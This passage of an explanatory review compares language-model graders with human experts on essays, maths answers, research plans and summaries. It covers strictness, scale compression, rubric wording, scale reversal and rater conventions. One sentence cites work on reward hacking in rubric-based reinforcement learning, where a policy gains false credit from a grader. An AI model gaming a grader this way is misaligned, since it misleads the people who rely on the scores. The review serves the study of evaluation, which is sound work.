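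Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 on the two-way scale and 0.53 to 0.57 on the three-way scale. They conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating.

That conclusion seems a little too strong. Some of the drop is due to chance, because random guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. Merging two verdicts also removes every disagreement over which of the two applies, whether or not it mattered. And a teacher may prefer a noisier mark that gives partial credit for two risk factors out of three to a steadier one that gives none.

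F1 stays the same if the models and the people swap verdicts, so we can't tell from these figures which were stricter. But the figures are consistent with Goel and colleagues' explanation. Sharma and colleagues applied one rounding rule to everyone's verdicts, whereas the experts and models who graded research plans rounded for themselves, apparently in opposite directions. Converted to macro F1 on a two-way scale, agreement on research plans is between about 0.39 and 0.57, well below 0.72. The tasks and criteria also differ, so the rounding rule may account for only part of the gap.

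Counting partial verdicts as failures lowered the three systems' overall scores by 6 to 8 percentage points but did not change their ranking. Google's system fell from 67.7% to 61.5%, for example, and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%.

The nugget evaluation that Pradeep and colleagues automated with GPT-4o is closer to the grading of summaries. Its main score counts only fully supported nuggets, so an answer gets no credit for a nugget that GPT-4o labels "partly supported", even if a human assessor would label it "supported". How often this happens cannot be determined from the agreement of 0.66 within single questions, when GPT-4o worked from the assessors' own list. That figure measures how similarly GPT-4o and the assessors rank the answers, and the ranking would not change if GPT-4o took the same amount off every answer. Measuring strictness requires the labels themselves, particularly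 the share of nuggets that assessors consider fully supported and the model does not.

### Essay marks and the strict-reader hypothesis

Essay marking provides much larger samples, although the marks usually cover a whole essay instead of single facts. In 2024, Anindita Kundu and Denilson Barbosa tested ChatGPT on ASAP, a widely used collection of English essays by school students that several people have marked. On one essay task, ChatGPT's average mark was 1.90, against 4.26 for a human rater. They suggested that models apply the rubric strictly, while human raters let strengths compensate for weaknesses. The gap in averages can't confirm this, because a grader that simply marks low would produce the same gap.

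In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. They used 3,352 essays from two ASAP tasks and 1,917 by university students learning English. Their main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Two human raters reached 0.72 on the ASAP essays, while no model exceeded 0.30 on those essays or 0.34 on the university essays.

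Some of that shortfall arises because models use the marking scale differently from human graders. On one ASAP task, with marks from 1 to 6, Llama 3's marks had a correlation of 0.57 with a human rater's but a weighted kappa of only 0.30. Unlike correlation, kappa is affected by differences in the average and spread of marks. GPT-3.5 did far worse, with a correlation of 0.12 and an average error of 2.8 points. Its marks were low and almost unrelated to the human ones, so rescaling could not have made them agree. If the ChatGPT in the 2024 test was a similar model, its average of 1.90 is poor evidence that it read the rubric strictly but competently.

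Mathew and colleagues also found that models tended to mark weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower. They describe this as compression of the scale, and the models' marks do often cluster around the middle. However, imperfect correlation alone produces the same difference between weak and strong essays. If two graders' marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, an essay that one grader marks two standard deviations above average will, on average, get a mark only one standard deviation above average from the other.

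Mathew and colleagues inspected essays by hand when the human and model marks were far apart. Among these essays, models often took marks off well-developed ones for minor spelling or grammar errors, which they pointed out in their feedback. They also gave some credit to short, thin essays for addressing the question. Mathew and colleagues infer from this that models take "a more literal approach to grading", and suggest that human raters forgive small slips when the content is good.

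They add that no one can test this suggestion about human raters with existing datasets. A software checker found at least one error in every essay with the top human mark, but an essay of several hundred words by a school student will nearly always contain one. Whether a deduction for spelling is excessive also depends on the rubric. On one of the two ASAP tasks, raters give separate marks for ideas, organisation, style and conventions, so a model that deducts something for spelling there may just be following the rubric. The deduction becomes excessive if it also lowers the mark for ideas.

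### Literal or merely harsh?

A harsh grader might take a point off every summary, while a literal grader might match the cardiologist's marks except that it gives no credit for "his shirt was soaked through". Both would have a lower average than the cardiologist. Adding a point to every mark would correct the harsh grader's results, but it would give most of the literal grader's students a point too many and still leave the student who wrote about the soaked shirt a point behind the others.

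Much of the essay research can't separate these two kinds of grader. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), which concerns zero-shot essay scoring, warns that models compress their marks and so misjudge the strongest and weakest writers. The University of Cambridge (2026) tested three leading systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays. They routinely undervalued essays that human examiners gave top marks and overvalued those the examiners ranked among the lowest. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites earlier work on psychology essays with the same result. Strictness could explain the low marks for the best essays, but not readily the high marks for the worst.

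One older result is evidence against literal reading. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 marked 60 master's essays in social science with four different prompts. A grader that read the criteria literally should give different marks when the criteria change, but changing the grading instructions made little difference to GPT-4's performance. This suggests that it relied on generic features of the essays and not on the stated criteria.

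Models sometimes grade more generously than humans. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that two versions of ChatGPT typically gave 50 undergraduate bioscience essays higher marks than human markers did. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared models with 37 German teachers on 20 school essays and found that the GPT models graded more generously than the teachers. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that models scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters.

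The research plans give the strongest evidence of false rejections, but much of the gap seems to come from the model graders being stricter across the board. GPT-5 accepted the fewest criteria, yet when choosing the better of two plans, it agreed with the majority of experts 75% of the time, more often than either of the other two graders. The experts found that the trained model satisfied 6 percentage points more criteria than the original model. On the full set of machine-learning goals, the three graders' scores showed an improvement of 5 to 7 points, even though they accepted far fewer criteria than the experts did.

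The best remaining support for the claim that models are too literal comes from individual verdicts, such as the rejected criterion on parameter ranges and the well-argued essays marked down for spelling. These examples are plausible but few, and in some the rubric arguably required the strict verdict. A direct test would reword listed facts without changing their meaning, split compound criteria into their parts, and count how many verdicts changed for models and for people.

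## When model graders depart from the rubric

Graders can also depart from a rubric in the student's favour. Suppose a rubric gives one point for the pressure behind Mr Miller's breastbone and another for its spread to his left arm, but a student writes only that he has "textbook cardiac chest pain". A model trained on thousands of descriptions of heart attacks may infer both findings and award both points. A teacher who wants the findings stated would award neither.

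Several studies in this section test rubric adherence by changing the rubric. If a grader follows the rubric, its score should change when the substance of the criteria changes, and stay the same when only their numbering or order does. None of these studies adds a correct unlisted fact to an answer, so they are evidence about adherence in general. They are still relevant to unlisted facts, because a grader that scores by its own standard may reward the relief at rest even though the rubric omits it.

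### How much the wording matters

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared three prompts with increasing amounts of instruction. The first asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. The second also named a criterion, such as "logicality". The third added a description of each score, from 1 for a story full of absurd things to 5 for a story that fully agrees with common sense. None of the prompts included a reference answer. A fourth condition used no prompt and measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to the model.

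The study used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.414 with the first prompt and 0.468 with the second. Adding level descriptions in the third prompt barely changed the correlation, which was 0.469. The descriptions raised Llama 3 70B's correlation from 0.349 to 0.367 and lowered Phi-3 Medium's from 0.367 to 0.334. Only two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained more than 0.05. On news summaries, the average correlation was 0.369 with the criterion's name and 0.376 with the full description. Perplexity's was higher, at 0.408, although that figure leaves out the GPT models. The descriptions helped most with less familiar criteria, such as whether a story is surprising.

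These small gains don't prove that the models ignored the descriptions. If a model already understands "coherence" the way the human raters do, defining it will change the scores very little. Correlation also stays the same if a rubric lowers every score by one point. And all of these models are now several generations old.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested much newer models and at first sight found the opposite. Six graders, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 at three reasoning-effort settings each, marked answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin uses "rubric" to mean the official answer plus any criteria and levels. For twelve of the questions, Lin first removed the criteria and levels, then the official answer as well.

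Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference. The intraclass correlation, the share of score variation that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders, went from 0.880 to 0.888, and scores rose by less than 2% of full marks. When Lin also removed the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. The graders could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve without it. On questions that required the official answer, the spread in scores between answers shrank to about a third of what it had been.

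The two studies are compatible, because descriptions of levels did little in either. The official answer mattered in Lin's experiment, and Murugadoss and colleagues never supplied one. A capable model may learn much more from an answer key than from a definition of coherence. Murugadoss and colleagues also compared models with people, while Lin compared six models with one another, so Lin's graders could agree even if they shared a mistake.

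Mr Miller's checklist is more like an answer key than a definition of coherence, because no grader could guess that the teacher had chosen the sweating and left out the relief at rest. A checklist of facts should therefore influence the score more than a set of quality levels does, though neither study tested this on summaries.

### The grader's own standard

LLM graders may apply their own standards of good writing even when given detailed instructions. *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?* (Donati, Savino and Torroni, 2025) tested this with 50 summaries of ten Italian news articles. GPT-4o wrote each summary to a set level of quality on one criterion, for instance by shuffling the content while keeping the facts correct. One expert scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency, relevance and ordering. The 24 graders ranged from small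 open-weight models to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Their prompts defined each criterion, divided it into sub-criteria, described all five score levels and gave scored examples from the whole scale.

Even so, the highest overall correlation with the expert's scores was 0.277, for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 reached 0.095 and GPT-4o 0.064. The paper's abstract reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Most models gave higher scores than the expert did, especially for fluency and coherence.

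The models agreed with one another much better than with the expert. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 14B come from different companies, yet their scores correlated at 0.725, while neither correlated with the expert's above 0.12. The two models apparently shared a standard that differed from the expert's. But there was only one expert, so some of the mismatch may reflect that person's habits. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found a similar pattern in academic writing by graduate students writing in a second language, where models nearly always agreed more with other models than with people.

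Donati and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models' reasons followed the rubric or relied on superficial cues. Each model explained every score in Italian. But they analysed only the scores and acknowledge that their measures do not assess the explanations, so this question remains open.

In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model that is now long outdated, to write rubrics for 12 middle-school science questions. One question is what happens to the particles of water and dye when a red-coated sweet goes into cold, room-temperature and hot water. Under the human rubric's four rules, an answer must identify both kinds of particle, say how they move, link faster movement to hotter water, and be a meaningful sentence. Wu and colleagues counted how many of the model's rules matched the human ones.

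There was a notable gap between the two sets of rules. Giving the model a human-written holistic rubric helped to narrow it, but showing the model answers that people had already graded did not. Those examples instead encouraged the model to rely on superficial features of high-scoring answers and skip the reasoning that the question is meant to test. A grader can pick up criteria from scored examples that the rubric omits, but apparently these are not always the right criteria.

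The University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025), an account of the same research, reports that the model's accuracy was 33.5% without a human rubric and just over 50% with one. Most of the tasks had three levels, and the test answers were balanced across levels, so 33.5% is about what guessing would achieve. The human rubric clearly influenced the scores, but nearly half were still wrong.

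The comparison of rules is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. A model that leaves out the "meaningful sentence" rule matches one fewer rule, even if it understands the physics. More importantly, the rubric a model writes on request may differ from the one it applies when grading.

### Credit for a plausible solution

Departures from a rubric are easier to see in mathematics, because a marker can check each required step. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and had experts mark them step by step. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each problem with a reference solution, a rubric for its steps and the student's answer, and told the models to reason about the steps before giving a score.

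Qwen matched the expert's score most often, on 38% of answers, and DeepSeek least often, on 26%. Qwen was off by at least two points on 26% of answers, Gemini on 29%, GPT-5.2 on 41% and DeepSeek on 49%. A second human marker who graded 50 of the answers matched the first on 82% and was never off by two points, so the rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

Mao and colleagues describe four of Gemini's large errors in detail, and in all four the score was too high. In one, the student had to simplify a trigonometric function and replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, which is twice the correct value. The student then solved the rest of the problem using the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini labelled the mistake a major error but gave 11.

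Gemini's explanation was that the later steps deserved credit for an error carried forward, because they followed logically from the wrong function. Some exam boards do mark this way, but the expert's rubric did not. The explanation also included the fact that the wrong function had the right minimum value by coincidence. Gemini had therefore identified the error but did not deduct the marks the rubric required.

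Another student had to prove that a sequence was geometric but checked only the first few terms, and then made a mistake in a sum. Gemini noticed both problems but deducted only one point for the missing proof, and gave 10 points in total where the expert gave 5.

In a third case, a student stated the side lengths of a triangle without showing how to find them, then calculated the correct area. Gemini treated the missing algebra as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of false credit, among others.

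These four cases are examples, and the error rates don't show how often the models scored too high overall. Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two points into three groups, with a model assigning the initial labels and experts correcting them. In 26 answers, the disagreement was over how many points to deduct for an error. Another 20 involved gaps in the student's logic, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

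None of the 64 fell into the category for valid methods that the rubric did not include. This category is the closest any of these studies comes to unlisted facts, and it gives no sign that Gemini was refusing credit for correct work outside the rubric. The remaining detailed case suggests the opposite, since Gemini gave 7 points for what it called a valid alternative method, while the expert saw an incomplete derivation and gave 1. But 14 school mathematics problems offer few legitimate alternatives compared with a summary, where almost every writer includes something different.

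Untidy student writing does not seem to explain the errors. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly misgraded answers in a standard format, and the grades for 89% of them were still off by at least two points. Asking Gemini to verify the solution before scoring it raised the share of large errors from 29% to 35%.

The models did much better on answers written by other models. Gemini matched the expert on 68% of these and 38% of the students' answers. This gap is a reason for caution about Lin's reassuring results, because Lin's graders marked only model-written work, apart from official answers and blank sheets.

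### Numbering and neighbouring criteria

If 5 means "excellent" on one scale and 1 means "excellent" on another, a grader that follows the descriptions should reach the same judgment with either. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers without changing the criteria. To compare the scores, they subtracted each reversed score from 6. A "good" summary gets 4 on the usual scale and 2 on the reversed one, which converts to 4. A grader that gives 4 on both scales has rated the same summary "good" on the first and "poor" on the second.

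Models' scores also vary between identical runs, so Kim and colleagues ran the usual scale twice and measured how much further agreement fell when they reversed it. The table gives the results for four of their seven graders on news summaries.

| Grader | Same score when repeated | Same score after reversal | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
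| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally reliable after the reversal, but Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when the scale is unchanged, so the numbering affects it far more than it affects GPT-5.4. The other three graders were GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120B and a larger Qwen3.5 model. Across all seven graders and five benchmarks, agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30. Averaging the scores from the original and reversed scales slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of the 14 combinations where Kim and colleagues made the comparison.

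The effect varied by criterion. Six of the seven graders, all but GPT-5.4, changed least on consistency, which asks whether the source supports the summary's claims, and most on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that graders change less when they can check a criterion against something external, such as the source text. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because safety criteria were among the most affected on another benchmark despite being fairly explicit.

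The experiment did not test people on the reversed scale, and some would surely make mistakes too. It also did not include yes-or-no verdicts, so its results apply more to scales such as the 0-to-2 criteria that Stadler and colleagues used than to checklists.

A grader's verdict on a checklist criterion can also change when it marks all the criteria in one reply. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on criteria judged one at a time with verdicts on the same criteria judged together. The graders were Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no checklists, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria. Because most conversations had many criteria, the whole set of verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. For Llama, the figures were 73% and 8%. Random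 variation doesn't explain this, since every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when nothing changed.

Scores shifted more when the grader judged more criteria together. On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3 32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 when it judged eight. Reordering the criteria also changed scores, as did adding criteria from an unrelated conversation. With these irrelevant criteria in the prompt, all of Qwen3 32B's scores stayed the same for only 20% of answers.

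The shifts go in both directions. In one example, Qwen3 14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factual support when it judged each separately. When it judged them together, it gave 4 and 2. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings moved closer together when given in a single reply, but Qwen3 14B's moved apart in this example. A teacher therefore can't correct for interference by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

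Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids interference, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. The paper has no human marks and uses GPT-4.1 as an outside reference on HealthBench. Qwen3 32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0%) than together (81.5%), while Qwen3 8B agreed more often when it judged them together (77.3%) than separately (72.9%). Related criteria may sometimes give a weak grader useful context. Some human evidence supports separate calls. In the study of second-language writing, models tended to agree better with people when they answered one criterion at a time.

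### Why one grader can be both too literal and too loose

Goel and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer than half of the research-plan criteria that experts accepted. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, gave 11 points to a mathematics answer that the expert gave 2. Differences between the two tasks probably explain this contrast better than the change of model does, though the newer model may be more generous.

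One difference is how strictly the human experts graded. The experts on research plans were lenient, while the mathematics experts withheld marks for steps the student had skipped. A moderately strict model would therefore seem too literal compared with the first group and too lenient compared with the second. The prompts also differed, and the one for research plans instructed the model to be strict.

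The grader's ability to fill the gap in an answer also seems to matter. Gemini could do the triangle problem itself, so it could supply the algebra the student left out. A grader can't do this as easily when a criterion asks for specific details or a justification only the writer could provide, and the lack of these was often the grounds for rejecting research plans. This would explain much of the pattern, but nobody has tested it by varying the kind of gap while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

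When a grader has little to check an answer against, it applies its own standard. In Lin's experiment, removing the official answer made scores more generous, and the Italian summaries got inflated scores for fluency and coherence. But a model's own standard can also be harsh. In Kundu and Barbosa's *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), both Llama and ChatGPT marked school essays lower than the human raters did.

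*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a Llama model and Qwen 2.5 72B on essays, programming and mathematics. Both models gave near-perfect scores to most mathematics answers, and these scores had almost no correlation with human scores. On essays, both models took marks off for informal language and non-native phrasing.

The grader could therefore infer from "textbook cardiac chest pain" that Mr Miller's pain spread to his left arm, yet deny the point for sweating to a student who wrote that Mr Miller's shirt was soaked through. A broad criterion, such as an overall score for clinical understanding, could give credit for mentioning that the pain eased at rest, but the rubric's wording seems to constrain the grader least on criteria of this kind.

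## What human experts reward beyond the rubric

The cardiologist who gave the summary of Mr Miller 5 out of 5 knew that the relief at rest matters, although the rubric doesn't list it. Subject knowledge is the most obvious thing experts add to a rubric. They also bring a sense of which facts a reader needs, norms from their training, some tolerance for small errors, and criteria that change as they read more answers. Some of these make a rating fairer or more accurate than the rubric alone would, and others make it worse.

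The most direct evidence on whether experts reward correct unlisted facts comes from exam rules that require markers to credit them, and from headache specialists' comments on what they valued in summaries. The rest of the evidence concerns how people use rubrics in general. None of the studies in this section added a correct unlisted fact to an answer and measured the change in experts' scores.

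### How raters arrive at a score

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, asked four trained raters to think aloud while they marked 24 short texts by English learners. The texts came from a test that the Australian government used to help decide immigration cases. The raters scored each text from 0 to 5 in four categories: task fulfilment, presentation, cohesion and grammar. Lumley coded 3,747 of their comments, and 89% concerned features that the rating scale names.

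In one of the difficult cases, however, a rater read a very short text that answered the task well. It matched the level 4 description for fulfilling the task, and she couldn't find a reason in the scale to go lower, but she felt that a 4 "should have more in it". She then looked for marks to take off in the other categories. She lowered presentation to 3 because of a couple of spelling errors, which Lumley describes as looking like a feeble pretext, and gave grammar a 3 after remarking that it was actually quite good.

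The rater wanted more ideas, though no category on the scale mentions them. A writer with more to say would presumably have received a higher score from her. If she marked the summary of Mr Miller, a mention of the relief at rest could raise the score without her deciding that it deserved a point, and the score sheet would show the credit under some other heading.

Lumley concludes that raters form an impression of a text and then use the wording of the scale to justify a score. If so, the 89% is weaker evidence of rubric adherence than it seems, because the raters knew they had to explain their scores in the scale's terms. Their explanations, like a model's, may be rationalisations.

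Training did not make the raters agree on awkward answers either. One task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, and two candidates instead argued that they deserved to win it. The trainers had discussed this issue with the raters and encouraged a tolerant view, but one rater still gave both texts a 1 for fulfilling the task. Another gave the first a 2 and the second a 3, apparently because the second was longer. A third found both texts relevant, and the fourth saw a problem with relevance only in the second.

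Lumley chose texts whose earlier scores had been surprising, so these struggles are probably less common in ordinary marking. Even on these texts, any two raters' scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.91. People can evidently reach similar scores without following the rubric the same way.

Erdosy (2001) quotes Vaughan's 1991 remark that raters, unlike computers, do not "internalize a predetermined grid that they apply uniformly to every essay". The comparison is now outdated, since Qwen3 32B changed its verdicts when irrelevant criteria appeared in the prompt.

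### Mark schemes with open credit

Some exam boards write the expert's discretion into the rubric. AQA's *The anatomy of a mark scheme* (2019) explains the mark schemes that this English board's examiners use. For longer answers, the mark scheme describes several levels of quality and lists "indicative content", meaning points that a student might make. AQA tells examiners that the list is not exhaustive and that they "must credit other valid points". A mark scheme for a June 2024 exam has the same rule (AQA, 2024).

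In one nine-mark sample question, media students analyse a cover of the magazine *Grazia* using postmodern ideas such as hyperreality. One point in the indicative content is that celebrity personas are representations with no reference to reality. Students can reach the top level without making every listed point, and they can earn marks for valid points that aren't listed.

Under this kind of mark scheme, a grader that gives no credit for a valid unlisted point departs from the rubric. Crediting unlisted facts conflicts with following the rubric only when the rubric is a closed list or doesn't specify whether it is one.

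AQA also tells examiners to choose the level that fits best overall and not to "pick holes" in small, weaker parts of an answer. An answer that is mostly at level 3 with a little at level 4 gets a mark near the top of level 3. The cardiologist who forgave a two-year error in Mr Miller's age applied much the same rule without having it in writing.

Examiners have less freedom than these instructions might suggest. Before marking starts, they read some scripts and meet to agree on alternative answers that the mark scheme does not cover. An examiner who later finds an unusual answer that nobody raised at the meeting must refer it to the lead assessment writer. The same ruling on the relief at rest would then apply to every student.

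Other mark schemes specify in advance how to mark most alternative answers. In AQA's (2019) science marking rules, "allow" introduces an alternative answer that earns credit, "ignore" covers irrelevant or insufficient information, and "do not accept" identifies a wrong answer. This works when a question has few correct answers, but nobody could list everything worth including in a patient summary.

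Open credit also has limits. Cambridge International's *If a candidate writes a response that does not answer* tells teachers that examiners disregard sections unrelated to any of the task's bullet points. This rule excludes irrelevant material, not relevant material that the rubric's author did not foresee. In a patient summary, it would exclude the colour of Mr Miller's shirt but not the relief at rest.

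### Criteria that change during marking

People need criteria to mark answers, but they often discover what the criteria should be while marking. Researchers call this criteria drift. For example, a teacher may notice after ten summaries that the strongest students all mention the relief at rest, and start to give a point for it. A student who mentioned it in the third summary misses that point unless the teacher goes back and marks the summary again.

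A rater's standard can drift even when the written rubric stays the same. The rater in Lumley's study who gave one off-topic text a 2 and the next a 3 reached the second score by looking back at the first. Her standard for the second text therefore depended partly on the order in which she read them.

AQA calls its mark scheme a working document. Examiners expand it in response to students' answers, but AQA makes these changes through the meeting before marking and through referrals. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) recommends a stricter procedure for law exams. An examiner who finds a defect in the rubric during marking should issue a new version, document the change and regrade every earlier script on the revised criteria.

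Drift also complicates comparisons between models and people. If the teacher's standard changed halfway through the pile, a model that applies the original rubric consistently will disagree with the later marks even if it makes no mistakes.

### What the headache specialists valued

Lozano and colleagues offer the most detailed account of what specialists value in a summary, though they did not test any model as a grader. Ten headache specialists, averaging almost 22 years of medical experience, each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using abstracts retrieved from the medical database PubMed. Each specialist then rated the four summaries for each of five questions without knowing who had written them, producing 50 sets of ratings.

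The specialists' summaries scored about the same as Sonnet's on the rubric. They averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, compared with 9.12 for Sonnet, and 8.86 for completeness, compared with 8.40. Both averaged 9.52 for conciseness. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the specialists preferred the human summary in 26 of the 50 sets, about twice as often as chance would predict with four summaries per set. Some of this preference probably reflects qualities that the rubric missed, and some may reflect a liking for summaries that sounded as if a colleague had written them.

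The specialists also guessed which summary a person had written, and 32 of their 50 guesses were right, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. When they were wrong, they chose Sonnet's summary nine times, GPT-4o's seven times and Llama's twice.

The most common reasons for these guesses were the focus of the information (14 mentions), completeness (12) and the quality of the references (12). Only reviewers who guessed correctly mentioned correctness, synthesis, AI mistakes, and up-to-date information or use of the full text. Lozano and colleagues highlight these four features and describe them as outside the rubric, but correctness was one of the rubric's categories. The other three go beyond the rubric at least in part, but each had only three or four mentions. Since 64% of all guesses were right, three mentions would all come from correct guessers about a quarter of the time by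 chance.

The comments are more useful than the counts. "AI mistakes" included summaries wrongly presented as systematic reviews. On synthesis, one specialist praised an author for "trying to help readers interpret the data as a clinician" instead of quoting it. Others valued contraindications, controversies that matter in practice, and judgments, some of them without references. A grader that credits only claims with a supporting citation would reject the unreferenced judgments.

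The comments about drug doses show why subject knowledge matters. One specialist correctly identified which summary a human had written but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges. Specialists also objected to doses that are not clinically relevant, such as 120 mg of the migraine drug atogepant. Lozano and colleagues explain that such doses may appear in trials without being approved for clinical use. A dose can match the source and still make a summary worse. A grader would miss this if it rewarded every accurate dose or ignored every dose absent from the rubric.

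### Conventions that the criteria leave out

Even when a criterion is listed, trained raters can understand it in a way that its wording doesn't convey. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for such differences in 5,003 judgments, each of one text on one criterion. They drew nine samples, called panels, from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. Two panels had only yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven were ordinal, meaning most of their criteria had ordered levels.

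Three of the graders were language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All five received the same criteria and no scored examples.

On all seven ordinal panels, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On a set of learner essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 among Jev and the three language models, and 0.18 between those graders and the labels. These four graders scored below the human raters, on average, on six of the seven ordinal panels, while the Decider did so on four.

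One explanation is that the raters followed conventions that the graders never saw. Rao and Callison-Burch propose several, and the clearest concerns those essays, which were written by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The grammar levels differ only in how common errors are: "throughout" at level 1, "many" at level 2, "some" at level 3, and so on, with no definition of how many errors count as "many". The raters had trained on this kind of writing and may have judged each essay against what such learners usually write. Both raters put one essay at level 2, but Jev and the three language models put it at level 1. Gemini justified its choice by pointing to errors in virtually every clause, which is a sensible reading of "throughout" for a grader that has never seen the other essays.

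The levels for cohesion, by contrast, describe features a reader can point to, such as transitional words. Jev and the language models chose the same cohesion level as the raters for 36% to 45% of essays, but the same grammar level for at most 19%.

Raters may also judge a text relative to others in the same collection. Two panels of chatbot replies had the same three-level criterion for how interesting a reply was. In one, the raters gave the top level 59% of the time, and Jev and the language models gave scores 0.7 to 1.0 levels lower than the raters did. In the other, the raters gave the top level 35% of the time, and the gap was at most 0.3 levels.

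Some conventions look more like bad habits. One factuality criterion reserved its top level for entirely accurate answers. Two of the three raters gave that level to an answer stating that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes, although these televisions are LCD screens with LED backlights. Jev and the language models chose "partially accurate". Another criterion was whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact, and the raters marked it as met in all 18 cases where there was no fact to use. On a criterion about whether a reply was understandable, raters also failed replies that contradicted themselves, although the wording did not require consistency.

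The raters in these last examples were crowd workers and dialogue researchers, so we may learn little from them about how a cardiologist marks. But they show that human raters can give labels that don't match the text, for reasons nobody would want a grader to copy.

Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory. They inferred the conventions from the graders' errors and did not test them by rewriting any criteria. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, which may have stated some of the supposedly unwritten rules. For the essays, the graders' text described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have encouraged the graders to compare learners with native speakers. A shared reluctance to give top scores, or similar training data, could also explain the results.

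Harsh grading would explain much of the three language models' disagreement with the essay labels. Raising all their scores by one level increases agreement from 14–30% to 47–60%. The scoring method exaggerates the harshness a little, because almost half of the labels fell halfway between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up.

The Decider's result is the hardest to reconcile with the explanation that graders lack unstated conventions. It read the same essay criteria without examples, yet in one configuration it matched the labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as individual raters matched their colleagues (51.4%). Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for this. They suggest giving graders sample essays for each level, and giving the criteria alone to untrained people. If untrained people also scored too low, the wording would probably be the cause.

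### Should a grader match the expert or the rubric?

The best argument for treating expert ratings as the target is that a rubric only approximates what its author cares about. If the teacher wants to know whether the student has understood Mr Miller, the cardiologist's rating of 5 may be a better guide than a count of five facts. Experts can also recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated.

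Nagl describes a study of legal answers that supports this view. Practising attorneys judged answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their judgments correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs (0.38) than with rubrics (0.20). Nagl cautions that the three levels differed in every respect at once, which makes them easier to rank than real answers, and that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers.

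The main objection is that experts are an inconsistent standard. Kundu and Barbosa doubted that the human scores in their essay study followed the rubric at all. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale, so an LLM grader could match one marker perfectly and be far from another.

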